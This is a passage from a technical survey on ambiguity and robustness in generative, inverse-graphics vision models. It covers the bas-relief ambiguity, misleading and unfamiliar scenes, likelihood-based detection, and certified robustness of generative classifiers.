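Sculptors have used a similar ambiguity since antiquity. A bas-relief is much shallower than its subject, yet from the front it seems to have full depth. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that shading and shadows cannot reveal the flattening. They consider a matte surface under distant lights, and a camera so far away that perspective disappears. If f(x, y) is the depth of the true surface at each image point, every surface of this form can produce the same images:

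λf(x, y) + μx + νy

Here λ flattens or stretches the relief, while μ and ν tilt it. Each change of shape needs a matching change of the light and of the albedo, which is the share of light that the surface reflects at each point. The reason is visible in the formula for the brightness of a matte surface:

brightness = albedo × (n · s) / |n|

The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and s gives the direction and strength of the light. Flattening the surface changes n, but a suitable change to s keeps n · s the same, and a new albedo cancels the change in |n|. For example, halving the relief turns a 45-degree slope into one of about 27 degrees. Doubling the sideways component of the light restores n · s, and making the paint on that slope 21% darker compensates for the change in |n|. The shadows also fall in the same places.

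A system that infers shape, paint and light together can therefore report a face at half its true depth with residuals of zero. If the albedo is known, or the lights are known to be equally strong, then three or more images under different lights leave only two possibilities, the true surface and its reverse in depth. If the images contain shadows, these can distinguish the two.

### Views that require a coincidence

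A drawing of a plain square could show a flat square or a wire-frame cube whose front edges exactly hide the edges behind them, and both fit the drawing perfectly. The generic-view principle favours the square, because the cube looks like this only from a special position.

Freeman (1993), in *Exploiting the Generic Viewpoint Assumption*, turned this principle into a probability. He averages the likelihood over variables that nobody needs to know precisely, such as the viewpoint or the direction of the light. When noise is low, the result is roughly the product of the fit at the best setting, the prior and a "genericity" term. With a perfect fit and one such variable x, that term is:

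1 / √(Σ (∂Iᵢ/∂x)²)

Iᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and the sum covers all pixels. If moving the light slightly would change the image a lot, only a narrow range of light directions could have produced the image, so the term is small.

One of Freeman's test images is a shaded blob that people see as a bump lit from the left or a dimple lit from the right. He found five surfaces that reproduce it equally well, each with its own light direction. Three of them are tube-like and reproduce the image only if the light lines up with their ridges. With equal priors, the bump and the dimple each had a relative probability of 1.0, and the tubes had 0.30, 0.23 and 0.30. So the principle favors surfaces that don't need this coincidence, but it doesn't distinguish the bump from the dimple.

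In another test, Freeman rendered a surface and added noise to the picture. He then found a nearly flat surface that, lit from a grazing angle, reproduces the noisy picture more closely than the original surface does, including much of the noise. The original surface still ranks higher, despite its worse fit.

| | Nearly flat surface | Original surface |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Genericity | 0.02 | 4.1 |
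| Product | 0.02 | 2.5 |

An auditor who rendered each surface once, under its reported light, would choose the wrong one. Rendering both again with the light moved slightly would reveal the problem, because the picture of the flat surface would change much more. This adds only one or two renderings per variable to an audit. But the principle is still an assumption about the world, and Yuille, Coughlan and Konishi showed that it resolves the bas-relief ambiguity by favouring flat objects.

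### Images designed to mislead

Misleading coincidences may be rare in nature, but people can create them. Chandra, Li and colleagues automated the process in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022). They wrote small Bayesian models of human vision as probabilistic programs, then used gradient descent to find scenes whose images lead those models to the wrong answer.

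They explain the idea with a thermometer. Suppose the daily high in summer averages 70°F with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. If the thermometer reads 100°F, the best estimate of the true temperature is 95.9°F. One can also work backwards from an estimate to a reading. For the best estimate to be 100°F, the thermometer would have to read 104.8°F. The team's programs solve the same kind of backwards problem for images.

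Chandra and colleagues used a program to search for scenes in which its model would infer the wrong colours for some pencil erasers. The model's prior favoured light close to daylight and treated all eraser colours as equally likely. They chose six of the resulting images and showed them to 60 people, 35 of whom passed the attention checks. Those 35 disagreed widely about the colours in the six images but reported similar colours for control images. The team had expected this spread because people assume different lighting.

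A second program arranged two tables that stand far apart but look stacked. A third searched for faces whose expression seems to change when the light comes from the opposite side. About 10% of its 100 runs gave results the team found compelling, and the best three still worked when 3D-printed and lit with a flashlight. The other runs failed most often because the model didn't match human perception. In unusual lighting, the model inferred the correct expression more reliably than people do.

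The team selected the images by hand and reported a study with outside viewers only for colour. The results establish that such images exist, but not how often they occur. These errors matter for auditing because they can occur without any malfunction in the models. The wrong scene is probable under the prior and fits the image, so a check of the residuals would pass it. An attacker who has a system's code could run the same kind of search, but an auditor could run it first to find the scenes the system gets confidently wrong.

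### Objects missing from the model

A model's posterior probabilities add up to one over the scenes it can represent, so any other scene gets no probability. Suppose a model contains only boxes two pixels wide, and the real object is three pixels wide. The depth readings are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 m. The two best scenes place a box on pixels 2 and 3 or on pixels 3 and 4, and treat the remaining short reading as an outlier. Each has a posterior probability of about 50%. With a 10% outlier rate, 41% of five-pixel images contain at least one outlier, so a single outlier is little reason to suspect the model. But both scenes show empty space where part of the object stands.

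Mirrors and glass cause the same problem in real rooms. A corridor can look identical through an open doorway, through a window, in a mirror and on a display, but a robot driving towards it would hit something at a different distance in each case. In *Less Than Meets the Eye*, Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) built a system that considers these four explanations, moves the camera, and compares the new view with what each explanation predicts.

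They also tested it in simulation on surfaces that none of its explanations covers: a spherical mirror, a curved display and a water-like surface. Without a check on the fit, the system assigned 60–66% of these cases to one of its explanations. They then added a residual test, which rejects every explanation if even the best one is off by more than 2 pixels.

| Surface outside the model | Wrong answers without the test | Wrong answers with the test |
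|---|---|---|
| Strongly curved mirror | 56.8% | 12.4% |
| Spherical mirror, curved display and water-like surface, combined | 62.5% | 49.1% |

The test caught only 4.2% of the water-like surfaces, because in about 96% of cases one of the available explanations, usually a flat mirror, fitted the image to within 2 pixels. This is direct evidence against the premise that a wrong scene leaves a visible residual, although a strongly curved mirror usually does leave one. When the team added a spherical mirror of known curvature to the list of explanations, the system's answers for curved mirrors were all correct. When they used a standard curvature instead of the true one, it was wrong on 43% of them.

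Karim and colleagues also measured how 12 neural networks that estimate depth from a single photograph handle real mirrors. On average, the networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass in 36.9% of 123 images. A system such as GenMatter, which treats a network's depth estimates as its data, would inherit these errors.

Measured depth can be just as misleading. *When Depth Lies* explains that a depth sensor pointed at a mirror reports the length of the light's path via the mirror, so a reflected chair appears to stand behind the wall. In one of its tests, Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images, had to judge whether a movement risked a collision. It was right 52.6% of the time with colour images alone and 36.0% with depth added (guessing would give 33.3%). People given the same readings did slightly better with depth, at 91.5% compared with 90.2%, so the model's drop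 came from how it used them.

A noise model that allows for outliers helps only while most of the readings are good. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a method that scales a network's depth estimate to match the sensor's readings. It fits random samples of the readings, which assumes that most of them are reliable. When a large pane of glass fills the image and the sensor returns plausible but wrong distances for it, most of the readings are wrong, and the method scales the estimate to match them. The same can happen in inverse graphics. With a fixed outlier rate, a scene that leaves out the glass and explains 70% of the readings will normally score higher than the true scene, which explains 30%.

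The obvious fix is to add what the model is missing. *Perceiving Fully Occluded Objects via Physical Simulation* (Yildirim, Siegel and Tenenbaum, 2016) does this for objects under a cloth. Its model simulates a cloth falling over a candidate object and then renders the result. People who saw an uncovered object and chose which of two covered objects matched it were right 80% of the time on average, and the model came close to that. A neural network trained on uncovered objects did no better than chance when both covered objects belonged to the same category. But the researchers gave the model the cloth's true properties and object rotations close to the true ones. The experiment shows that adding one physical process can let a model account for a new class of images, though a designer still has to think of adding it.

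### Models that can fit anything

Adding to a model can go too far. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns from photographs how opaque each point in a scene is and what colour it has from each direction. The colour has to depend on direction because shiny surfaces look different from different sides.

Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) showed in *NeRF++* that this freedom can conceal any error of shape. They trained a NeRF to represent a bulldozer as a sphere. For each pixel of each training image, they followed the camera's ray to the sphere and gave that point the pixel's colour, but only as seen from that direction. Because the network was free to fit every view this way, it reproduced the 50 training images very well despite the completely wrong shape, but it failed on new viewpoints.

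Ordinary NeRFs mostly avoid this. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which makes it hard for a point's colour to change abruptly with viewing direction, as a wrong shape usually requires. When they removed this restriction, the quality of new views fell. The restriction works like a prior, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the network's design. It is also hard to set correctly. *VDN-NeRF* (2023) reports that a network with too little freedom cannot reproduce shiny surfaces, while too much freedom permits false shapes.

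Probability theory has a penalty for excess flexibility. The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability that M would generate the data if someone drew scenes at random from its prior:

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | S, M) p(S | M) dS

A model that can produce many different images must spread its probability among them, so each image gets little. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the physicist David MacKay, in which what looks like a block is visible on both sides of a tree. It could be one block, or two blocks of equal height that meet behind the trunk. If blocks come in ten equally common heights, two blocks match only one time in ten, so the matching heights favor one block even if both explanations were equally probable beforehand. Freeman's genericity term applies the same penalty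 to viewpoints and lights.

The five depth readings from the original example show how large the penalty can be when we compare two models. The first places a single two-pixel box in any of four positions. The second, a free model, lets each pixel have any distance up to 5 m. Both use the noise model with 10% outliers.

| | Box model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the best scene | 227 | 614 |
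| Marginal likelihood | 57 | 0.00032 |

The free model can match every reading exactly, so its best scene fits 2.7 times better than the box model's. But the box model's marginal likelihood is about 180,000 times higher.

That number depends on the priors. If the free model allowed distances only between 1.5 and 3.5 m, the odds would fall to about 2,500 to 1, even though each model's best fit would be the same. A designer can also avoid the penalty by writing the prior after seeing the data. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, a model that puts all its probability on the observed data has the highest possible marginal likelihood but is overfitted. An auditor should therefore insist on a prior fixed before the test images existed.

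Lotfi and colleagues mainly object that the marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicted the data before learning from them, while users usually care how well it will predict new data afterwards. A vague prior lowers the marginal likelihood even if a few observations would correct it, and in some of their experiments with neural networks, a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions. They partly address this by training the model on some of the data and scoring its predictions only on the rest. For images, this means fitting the scene to some views and scoring it on others, the kind of test that revealed the error in the spherical bulldozer.

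No version of the penalty will distinguish the box from the panel when all the data come from the front, because a model with only panels is as constrained as one with only boxes and predicts the same readings.

### What more evidence can cure

| Remedy | Scenes that render alike | Missing objects | Excess flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| More views or motion | Often resolves them, if the movement is large and known | May expose the error | Exposes it if some views are kept out of the fit |
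| Touch | Resolves them where contact is made | May expose the error | May expose the error |
| Another kind of sensor | Resolves them if they affect that sensor differently | May expose the error | May expose the error |
| Reporting the whole posterior | Reveals the alternatives | No help | Reveals alternative shapes, if the search finds them |
| Adding to the model | No help | Cures it for the objects added | Can make it worse |

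A second view settles whether the object is a box or a panel. Suppose the sensor moves sideways until two of its pixels would fall on the side of the object if it is a box, or on the wall behind it if it is a panel. Under the noise model with 10% outliers, both pixels are about 33,000 times more likely to return the distance to the wall if the object is a panel than if it is a box. Even in the warehouse, where the prior odds are 50 to 1 for a box, those two readings make the odds about 650 to 1 for a panel.

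Small movements are much less useful against the bas-relief ambiguity. Belhumeur and colleagues show that a face turned by 5 degrees looks nearly identical to a flattened version turned by 7 degrees and a stretched version turned by 3.5 degrees. A system that doesn't know the exact angle cannot tell them apart. Knowing the camera's position at each view helps a great deal. According to *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011), under a different model of lighting, calibrated cameras leave only the overall scale undetermined. A single known length would settle the scale, as it would for the toy bear and the real one.

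The choice of movement also matters. When Karim and colleagues recorded a real mirror with a hand-held camera, their system was right 87.7% of the time if it chose the view that best distinguished between its explanations, compared with 33.3% if it chose a view at random. A strong prior can also override the evidence from motion. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) notes that people see a hollow mask as an ordinary face even when it moves, and see its rotation in reverse.

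Touch avoids the ambiguities of light. A finger or a bumper stops at the glass whatever is visible behind it, and a gripper that reaches behind the panel finds no box. But touch tests only one spot at a time, and a vehicle cannot use it to check whether a surface is solid.

Other sensors can test a surface from a distance, but each has weaknesses. *GlassFormer* (2026), which presents a system that finds glass with radar, reports that ultrasound can confirm a transparent surface at short range, but with poor spatial detail and a lot of noise. It also reports that polarisation cameras, which detect how glass changes reflected light, are expensive. Heat can also help tell a bump from a dimple. *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading* (2026) combines the flow of heat through an object with ordinary shading. In simulations, this method mostly resolved the ambiguity when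 the light came from near the camera, but the results were worse with low-angle light or high-contrast surface patterns.

If no further evidence is available, a system can at least report the alternatives. *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (2024) criticises methods that return only the best shape for an ambiguous image, and presents a method that returns several. The system in *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* (2025) interprets a painting of a pumpkin either as a solid orange object or as a flat, painted surface. Video of a moving object narrows its range of answers. A robot that receives both interpretations can plan for the nearer surface. But a posterior covers only the scenes in the model, and in the example with the three-pixel object, the posterior was split evenly between two wrong scenes.

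A system can also decline to answer. No available camera movement could resolve some of Karim and colleagues' simulated scenes. One version of their system gave confident answers to 76.4% of these scenes with abstention switched off, and to none with it switched on. The best version answered 61% of all the scenes, all correctly. For the other 39%, a robot would need a safe way to act without knowing what is in front of it.

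## Robustness to altered and unfamiliar images

Ordinary classifiers often do badly on images that someone has altered slightly and on images unlike those they were trained on. A change too small for people to notice can switch the label, and a classifier trained on real bears in forests and toy bears in bedrooms may label a toy bear in a forest as real.

In principle, generative models should be harder to fool than discriminative ones. A discriminative model can rely on any pattern that predicts the label, such as a faint texture or the background, and ignore the rest of the image. A generative model has to explain the whole image, so an attacker would have to change enough of it to make a wrong explanation fit better than the right one.

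The argument covers explicit scene models, such as Bayes3D's, which describe objects and poses and use a renderer to predict the image. It also covers learned image densities, neural networks that estimate how probable an image is, usually separately for each class. A reader can't identify objects or distances inside these networks. A generative classifier picks the class under which the image is most probable. Researchers have tried most of the relevant attacks and proofs on learned densities, and only some of the results apply to explicit scene models.

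### One generative model per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each has a decoder network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of its digit, and an encoder network that estimates z from an image. The team used the encoders only in training, because attackers can mislead an encoder just as they can any other neural network.

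To classify an image, their program searches instead. For each digit it tries 8,000 random values of z, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Apart from a constant, the score of digit c is:

−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z)

Here x is the image, G_c(z) is the picture the decoder produces, σ is the width of the noise model, and the penalty grows as z becomes less typical under the prior. The model classifies the image as the digit with the best score. The team called the model ABS, for analysis by synthesis, although it is a learned density model.

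Testers measure robustness by looking for the smallest change to an image that makes a model give a wrong answer. The L2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all pixels, the L∞ size is the largest change at any one pixel, and the L0 size is the number of pixels changed. The table gives the median of the smallest changes found, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Adversarial training, or training a network on altered images, was the strongest defence known at the time.

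| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

ABS was clearly the hardest to fool by the L2 measure, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained network had been trained to resist L∞ changes, and by the other two measures it was hardly better than the plain network, or worse. But ABS did badly by the L∞ measure, with its accuracy falling to 8% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Part of the reason is that changing each of 784 pixels by 0.3 is also a large L2 change, of size 8.4. Rounding the pixels helps a great deal here, but it also raised a plain network's median from 0.08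 to 0.34, so much of the gain doesn't come from using generative models.

The altered images that ABS misclassified often looked like something between two digits, and a person might hesitate over them. Schott and colleagues also searched for meaningless images that each model would classify as a "1" with at least 90% confidence. They found such images for both networks but not for ABS, which adds a small constant to every digit's likelihood so that the probabilities become nearly equal when no digit fits.

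All these distances are upper limits, because a better attack might find a smaller change. An earlier test had put the median L2 distance for the adversarially trained network above 5, and a different kind of attack brought it down to 1.4. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may also have had an unfair advantage, because its search hides the gradients that many attacks use. They designed an attack specifically for its structure, but ruling out a better attack would require a proof.

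### How far an image can change before the answer flips

Suppose the best picture from the right digit's model misses the image by an L2 distance r, and the best picture from any wrong digit's model misses it by d. An attacker now changes the image by a distance ε. By the triangle inequality, the right digit's picture is at most r + ε from the altered image, and every wrong picture is at least d − ε from it. The right digit therefore stays ahead as long as:

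r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r)/2

If r is 2 and d is 5, no change smaller than 1.5 can flip the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. This leaves out the penalty on z, which changes the safe distance to (d − r)/2 − σ²K/(d + r), where K is the penalty on the right digit's z minus the smallest possible penalty.

For the MNIST test images, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed safe distance of 0.69. An earlier method with guarantees for ordinary networks had reached 0.48 at similar accuracy. The attacks on ABS needed a median distance of 2.3, far more than the team could prove safe.

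The bound depends on the search finding the global minimum, the closest picture that any wrong digit's model can draw. Any picture of the right digit will do, since a closer one would only widen the margin, but missing a closer picture of a wrong digit can invalidate the guarantee. If the search finds d = 5 but misses a picture at a distance of 3, the proven margin is only 0.5. The program must also find an equally good picture of the right digit when it receives the altered image. Schott and colleagues argue that their search comes very close to the minimum because z is short and the score is smooth. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds gave an error of only 0.005 on the average. This is good evidence that the search is consistent, though all the runs could still miss the same picture.

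The derivation doesn't depend on digits or neural networks, so it also applies to an explicit scene model with Gaussian noise. In the example with five depth readings, the box on pixels 2 and 3 misses the readings by 0.14 m in L2 distance. The nearest rival position, on pixels 1 and 2, misses them by 1.35 m. The search covers all four possible positions, so the assumption holds. If the prior gives the positions equal probability, no change to the readings with an L2 size below 0.60 m can alter the inferred position. But a box and a panel with the same front fit the readings equally well, so d equals r and the safe distance for telling them apart is zero.

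The noise model also affects which changes are dangerous. With Gaussian noise, an attacker who controls only the reading at pixel 2 can make hypothesis B (the box on pixels 3 and 4) beat hypothesis A by raising that reading from 2 m to just over 3 m. With the 10% outlier rate, the attacker can achieve a tie at best, because that reading can favour B by at most 181 to 1 and pixel 4 still favours A by 181 to 1.

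An auditor might also want to know how wrong the model's own probabilities could be before the answer changes. In the forest example, the prior favoured a real bear by 20 to 1 and the seam favoured a toy by 50 to 1. "Toy" remains the better answer until the prior odds for a real bear reach 50 to 1, which is 2.5 times the assumed odds. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) defines such a margin for generative classifiers in general, as how far a set of models around the original can widen before some model in the set changes the answer. The paper calculates it for two relatively simple kinds of classifier. With an explicit scene model, an auditor could use the calculation to find which written assumptions most need checking.

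### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

The ABS bound certifies one image at a time. A general guarantee would be more useful, but Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that no degree of closeness to the truth guarantees that a generative model is hard to fool, or even that it gives a low likelihood to the images that fool it.

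The counterexample replaces images with points in a high-dimensional space, which has 200 dimensions in one version. In that version, class 0 and class 1 are equally common. Of the class 0 points, 99.9% lie in a thin shell between 1 and 1.1 units from the centre, and 0.1% lie inside it. Nearly all class 1 points lie between 2 and 3 units from the centre, and only 0.001% lie within 1 unit. A point within 1 unit of the centre therefore has a 99% probability of belonging to class 0.

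The model matches the true distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. This is nearly correct, because in 200 dimensions only about one part in 190 million of the ball's volume lies within 1 unit of the centre. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the model and the truth is at most 0.02 nats in either direction. But the model places almost no class 0 probability in the inner region, so it assigns any point there to class 1 with a probability of 99.95%.

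An attacker can make the model confidently misclassify any class 0 point in the shell by moving it inwards by at most about 0.1 units. The point's true class is still 0. The move also raises the point's likelihood, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs would let it through. Almost half of all the data are vulnerable to this attack. Fetaya and colleagues show that the construction works for any desired accuracy and any size of change, given enough dimensions.

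Real images may not have this geometry, and the result does not contradict the bounds that Schott and colleagues calculated for particular images. But it shows that a good average fit does not guarantee robustness. This also applies to explicit scene models, which can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about a rare region close to many ordinary images.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond artificial examples. ABS reached only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Fetaya and colleagues used flows, networks designed to compute the exact probability density of any image. Their best flow correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST digits and 84.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs. They then tested whether small changes to an image could produce a wrong label while keeping the likelihood high enough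 to avoid rejection.

| Test | Digits, L2 change up to 1.5 | Photographs, L2 change up to 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that uses the model's gradients | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Attack that uses only the model's decisions | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded undetected, for two versions of the flow. A tester who tried only the first attack would have thought the photograph model fairly robust. The second attack succeeded against it every time, with changes less than a tenth as large as those allowed for digits.

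To find out why, the team blended pairs of real images from different classes. A half-and-half blend of two digits looks wrong, and the digit model usually gave it a low probability. Only 0.5% of 1,487 digit pairs stayed above the rejection threshold throughout the blend from one image to the other. For photographs, all 1,179 pairs did, and the blends were slightly more probable on average under the model than the real images. The model had no region of low probability between a cat and a lorry, for example, so an attacker could move from one to the other without triggering the detector.

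Fetaya and colleagues blame the failure to detect blended images on detail unrelated to the class. They pasted MNIST digits onto photographic backgrounds, which made the images much harder to model but only slightly harder to classify, with accuracy still at 98%. Blended images now went undetected, as they had with photographs.

This is partly because training a model only to maximise likelihood does very little to make it learn the class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and the flow needs about 3.5 bits to describe each, so the log-likelihood of a whole image runs to thousands of nats. Knowing which of C classes the image belongs to contributes at most log C, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. When the team trained another kind of density model only to maximise likelihood, it classified just 25% of the images correctly. Giving the class much more weight in training raised this to 86%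 but lowered the likelihood somewhat.

An explicit scene model can leave out some of this detail by design, for example by predicting only depth.

### Likelihood as a detector of unfamiliar images

Learned generative models often fail to detect unfamiliar images by their low likelihood. A model can be 99.999% sure of the right class out of ten if the image's log-likelihood under that class is 13.8 nats higher than under each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as "about 6", which is in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods vary between ordinary images by far more than this, so an image paired with the wrong class does not stand out as improbable.

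Fetaya and colleagues cite a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that learned density models often give a higher likelihood to images from a different collection than to the images they were trained on.

This can happen even when a density is exactly right. If images are made of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the single most probable image is plain grey, with a log-likelihood about 1,536 nats above that of a typical image. Almost every image drawn from this distribution looks like noise, and a plain grey one practically never occurs. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would accept the grey image.

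Attackers can also change the likelihood directly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) describe a flow that gave a photograph of a frog a score of 1.6 (lower scores mean more probable images). Changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels raised the score to 150, though the frog was still easy to recognise. An altered image of random noise scored only 4.2. The team made the scores much more stable by training on a mixture of original and altered images, with little loss of performance on unaltered ones.

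Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, proved a lower bound on the likelihood that a variational autoencoder assigns to an image when every pixel can vary within a set range. Their method calculates this bound from the highest and lowest values that each part of the autoencoder can take, and training then raises the bound. This protects familiar images from appearing unfamiliar, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making an unfamiliar image appear familiar, which Condessa and Kolter describe as substantially harder. They also observe that defences based on generative models had not shown a clear advantage over adversarial training.

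Explicit scene models allow a better test than a simple threshold, because their noise model predicts how large the residuals should be. With 10,000 independent depth readings and Gaussian noise, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by σ², should be close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. An image with no residuals has the highest possible likelihood for its scene, but it fails this test, as does an image with huge residuals. The test doesn't depend on training images, because the engineer can measure σ directly. It still misses any unfamiliar object that some scene in the model reproduces well. In the tests by Karim and colleagues, for example, a flat mirror reproduced most of the water-like surfaces.

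### Diffusion models as classifiers

Learned densities have improved greatly since 2019, mainly because of diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. To classify an image with one, a program adds noise and has the network remove it once for each class, on the assumption that the image belongs to that class. The program repeats this at many noise levels and picks the class with the smallest average error. The errors give approximate log-likelihoods for the classes, which Bayes' rule converts into probabilities.

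Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, made the comparison between classes far more efficient by using the same noisy copies for every class. The restoration error varies a lot with the particular noise added, and sharing the noise cancels most of this variation. As few as eight noise levels are then enough for good accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This also helps explain how generative classifiers can work when the class accounts for only 2.3 nats of an image's log-likelihood. A classifier compares the likelihoods of the same image under different classes, so the thousands of nats due to irrelevant detail mostly cancel. They don't cancel when a detector of unfamiliar images compares the likelihoods of different images. Better classification by diffusion models is therefore no reason to trust their likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images.

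Chen and colleagues first proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. The resulting guarantee is weak. It can never exceed an L2 distance of 0.39, and on average it covered only 0.156. For larger distances they turned to randomized smoothing, which has the classifier label thousands of copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of:

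R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. *RRISE* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any change within this distance, whatever its source. It holds only with high probability, because the program estimates p_A from a sample.

Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the share it labelled correctly with a guarantee up to each distance, alongside the results for the best earlier diffusion-based method, which used extra training data.

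| L2 distance | Earlier method | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 37.4% | 38.2% |

This is far from the 54% that ABS managed on unaltered photographs, and it comes with proofs. The distances are still small. A change with an L2 size of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two brightness levels out of 255.

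With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, certifying one small photograph takes at least 100 million runs of the network, and Chen and colleagues put the figure at a billion. By comparison, RRISE reports that ordinary smoothing takes up to 100,000 samples per image on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. That adds up to more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each.

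The larger guarantees come from randomized smoothing, which works for any classifier, and from the diffusion model's accuracy in labelling noisy copies. They do not come from Bayes' rule or from modelling the whole image. An ordinary classifier can get the same benefit if a diffusion model cleans the noisy copies first. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains an ordinary classifier to cope with the mistakes of this cleaning step, and reports the best certified accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 at distances of 0.75 and 1.0. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead applies a Bayes classifier to the features that a pretrained network computes. The classifier's density model describes features rather than pixels, so an auditor cannot compare its predictions with the photograph.

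### Learning the object or the background

Most unfamiliar images arise without an attacker. A common cause of failure on them is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happened to accompany the label in its training data. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether generative classifiers are less prone to this.

The team used five standard tests. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the training photographs include very few blond men. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years, and CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic. The team trained a diffusion model on each image collection and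 a language model on the comments. The discriminative methods included three designed to counter shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples or on the unfamiliar source.

| Test | Standard classifier | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
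| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier came first on all five tests, although it practically tied on CelebA. It was also more accurate on familiar examples in three of the tests. On familiar comments in CivilComments, however, it was 79.8% accurate, compared with 90.6% for the standard classifier.

Part of the large gain on Waterbirds comes from a network, trained on other data, that compresses the images before the diffusion models use them. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple statistical compression fitted to each collection, accuracy fell to 61.7% on Waterbirds and rose to 93.8% on Camelyon17. Both are still well above the discriminative results. The diffusion models were also about 15 times as large as the smallest discriminative networks, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.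 On CivilComments, the generative models kept their advantage when both kinds of model had the same size and design.

Li and colleagues think this happens because a generative model keeps learning from easy examples after a discriminative model has mostly stopped. Once a discriminative model uses the background to label most birds correctly, its error on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A generative model still has to predict the shape of the bird. In support of this, they found that during training on CivilComments, the learning signal from the majority of examples quickly disappeared for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

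They also found conditions under which the advantage disappears. In a simulation, each example had one reliable feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. A simple generative method needed as few as 16 examples to learn to ignore the shortcut, while a discriminative one needed thousands. But when the team made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method became worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and they concluded that neither approach is always better.

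An auditor can inspect the examples of each class that a learned density generates, but these images do not reliably show what the classifier uses. As training on CelebA went on, the model generated blond men more readily, a sign that it was separating hair colour from gender. However, Li and colleagues point out that one can mix any other image density into all the classes equally. If the classes are equally common, the classifications stay exactly the same, but nearly all the generated images can come from the other density. One of their models also reached 90% accuracy while its images still had obvious flaws.

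Explicit scene models can also contain shortcuts, such as a prior in which toy bears occur only in bedrooms, but an auditor can find them by reading the prior. With either kind of classifier in these experiments, the auditor has to find the shortcut by testing.

Speed is also a problem here. The team used 100 noisy copies per class for most of the image tests, and they say diffusion-based classifiers currently require too much computation to be practical.

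### Infer3D and unfamiliar views

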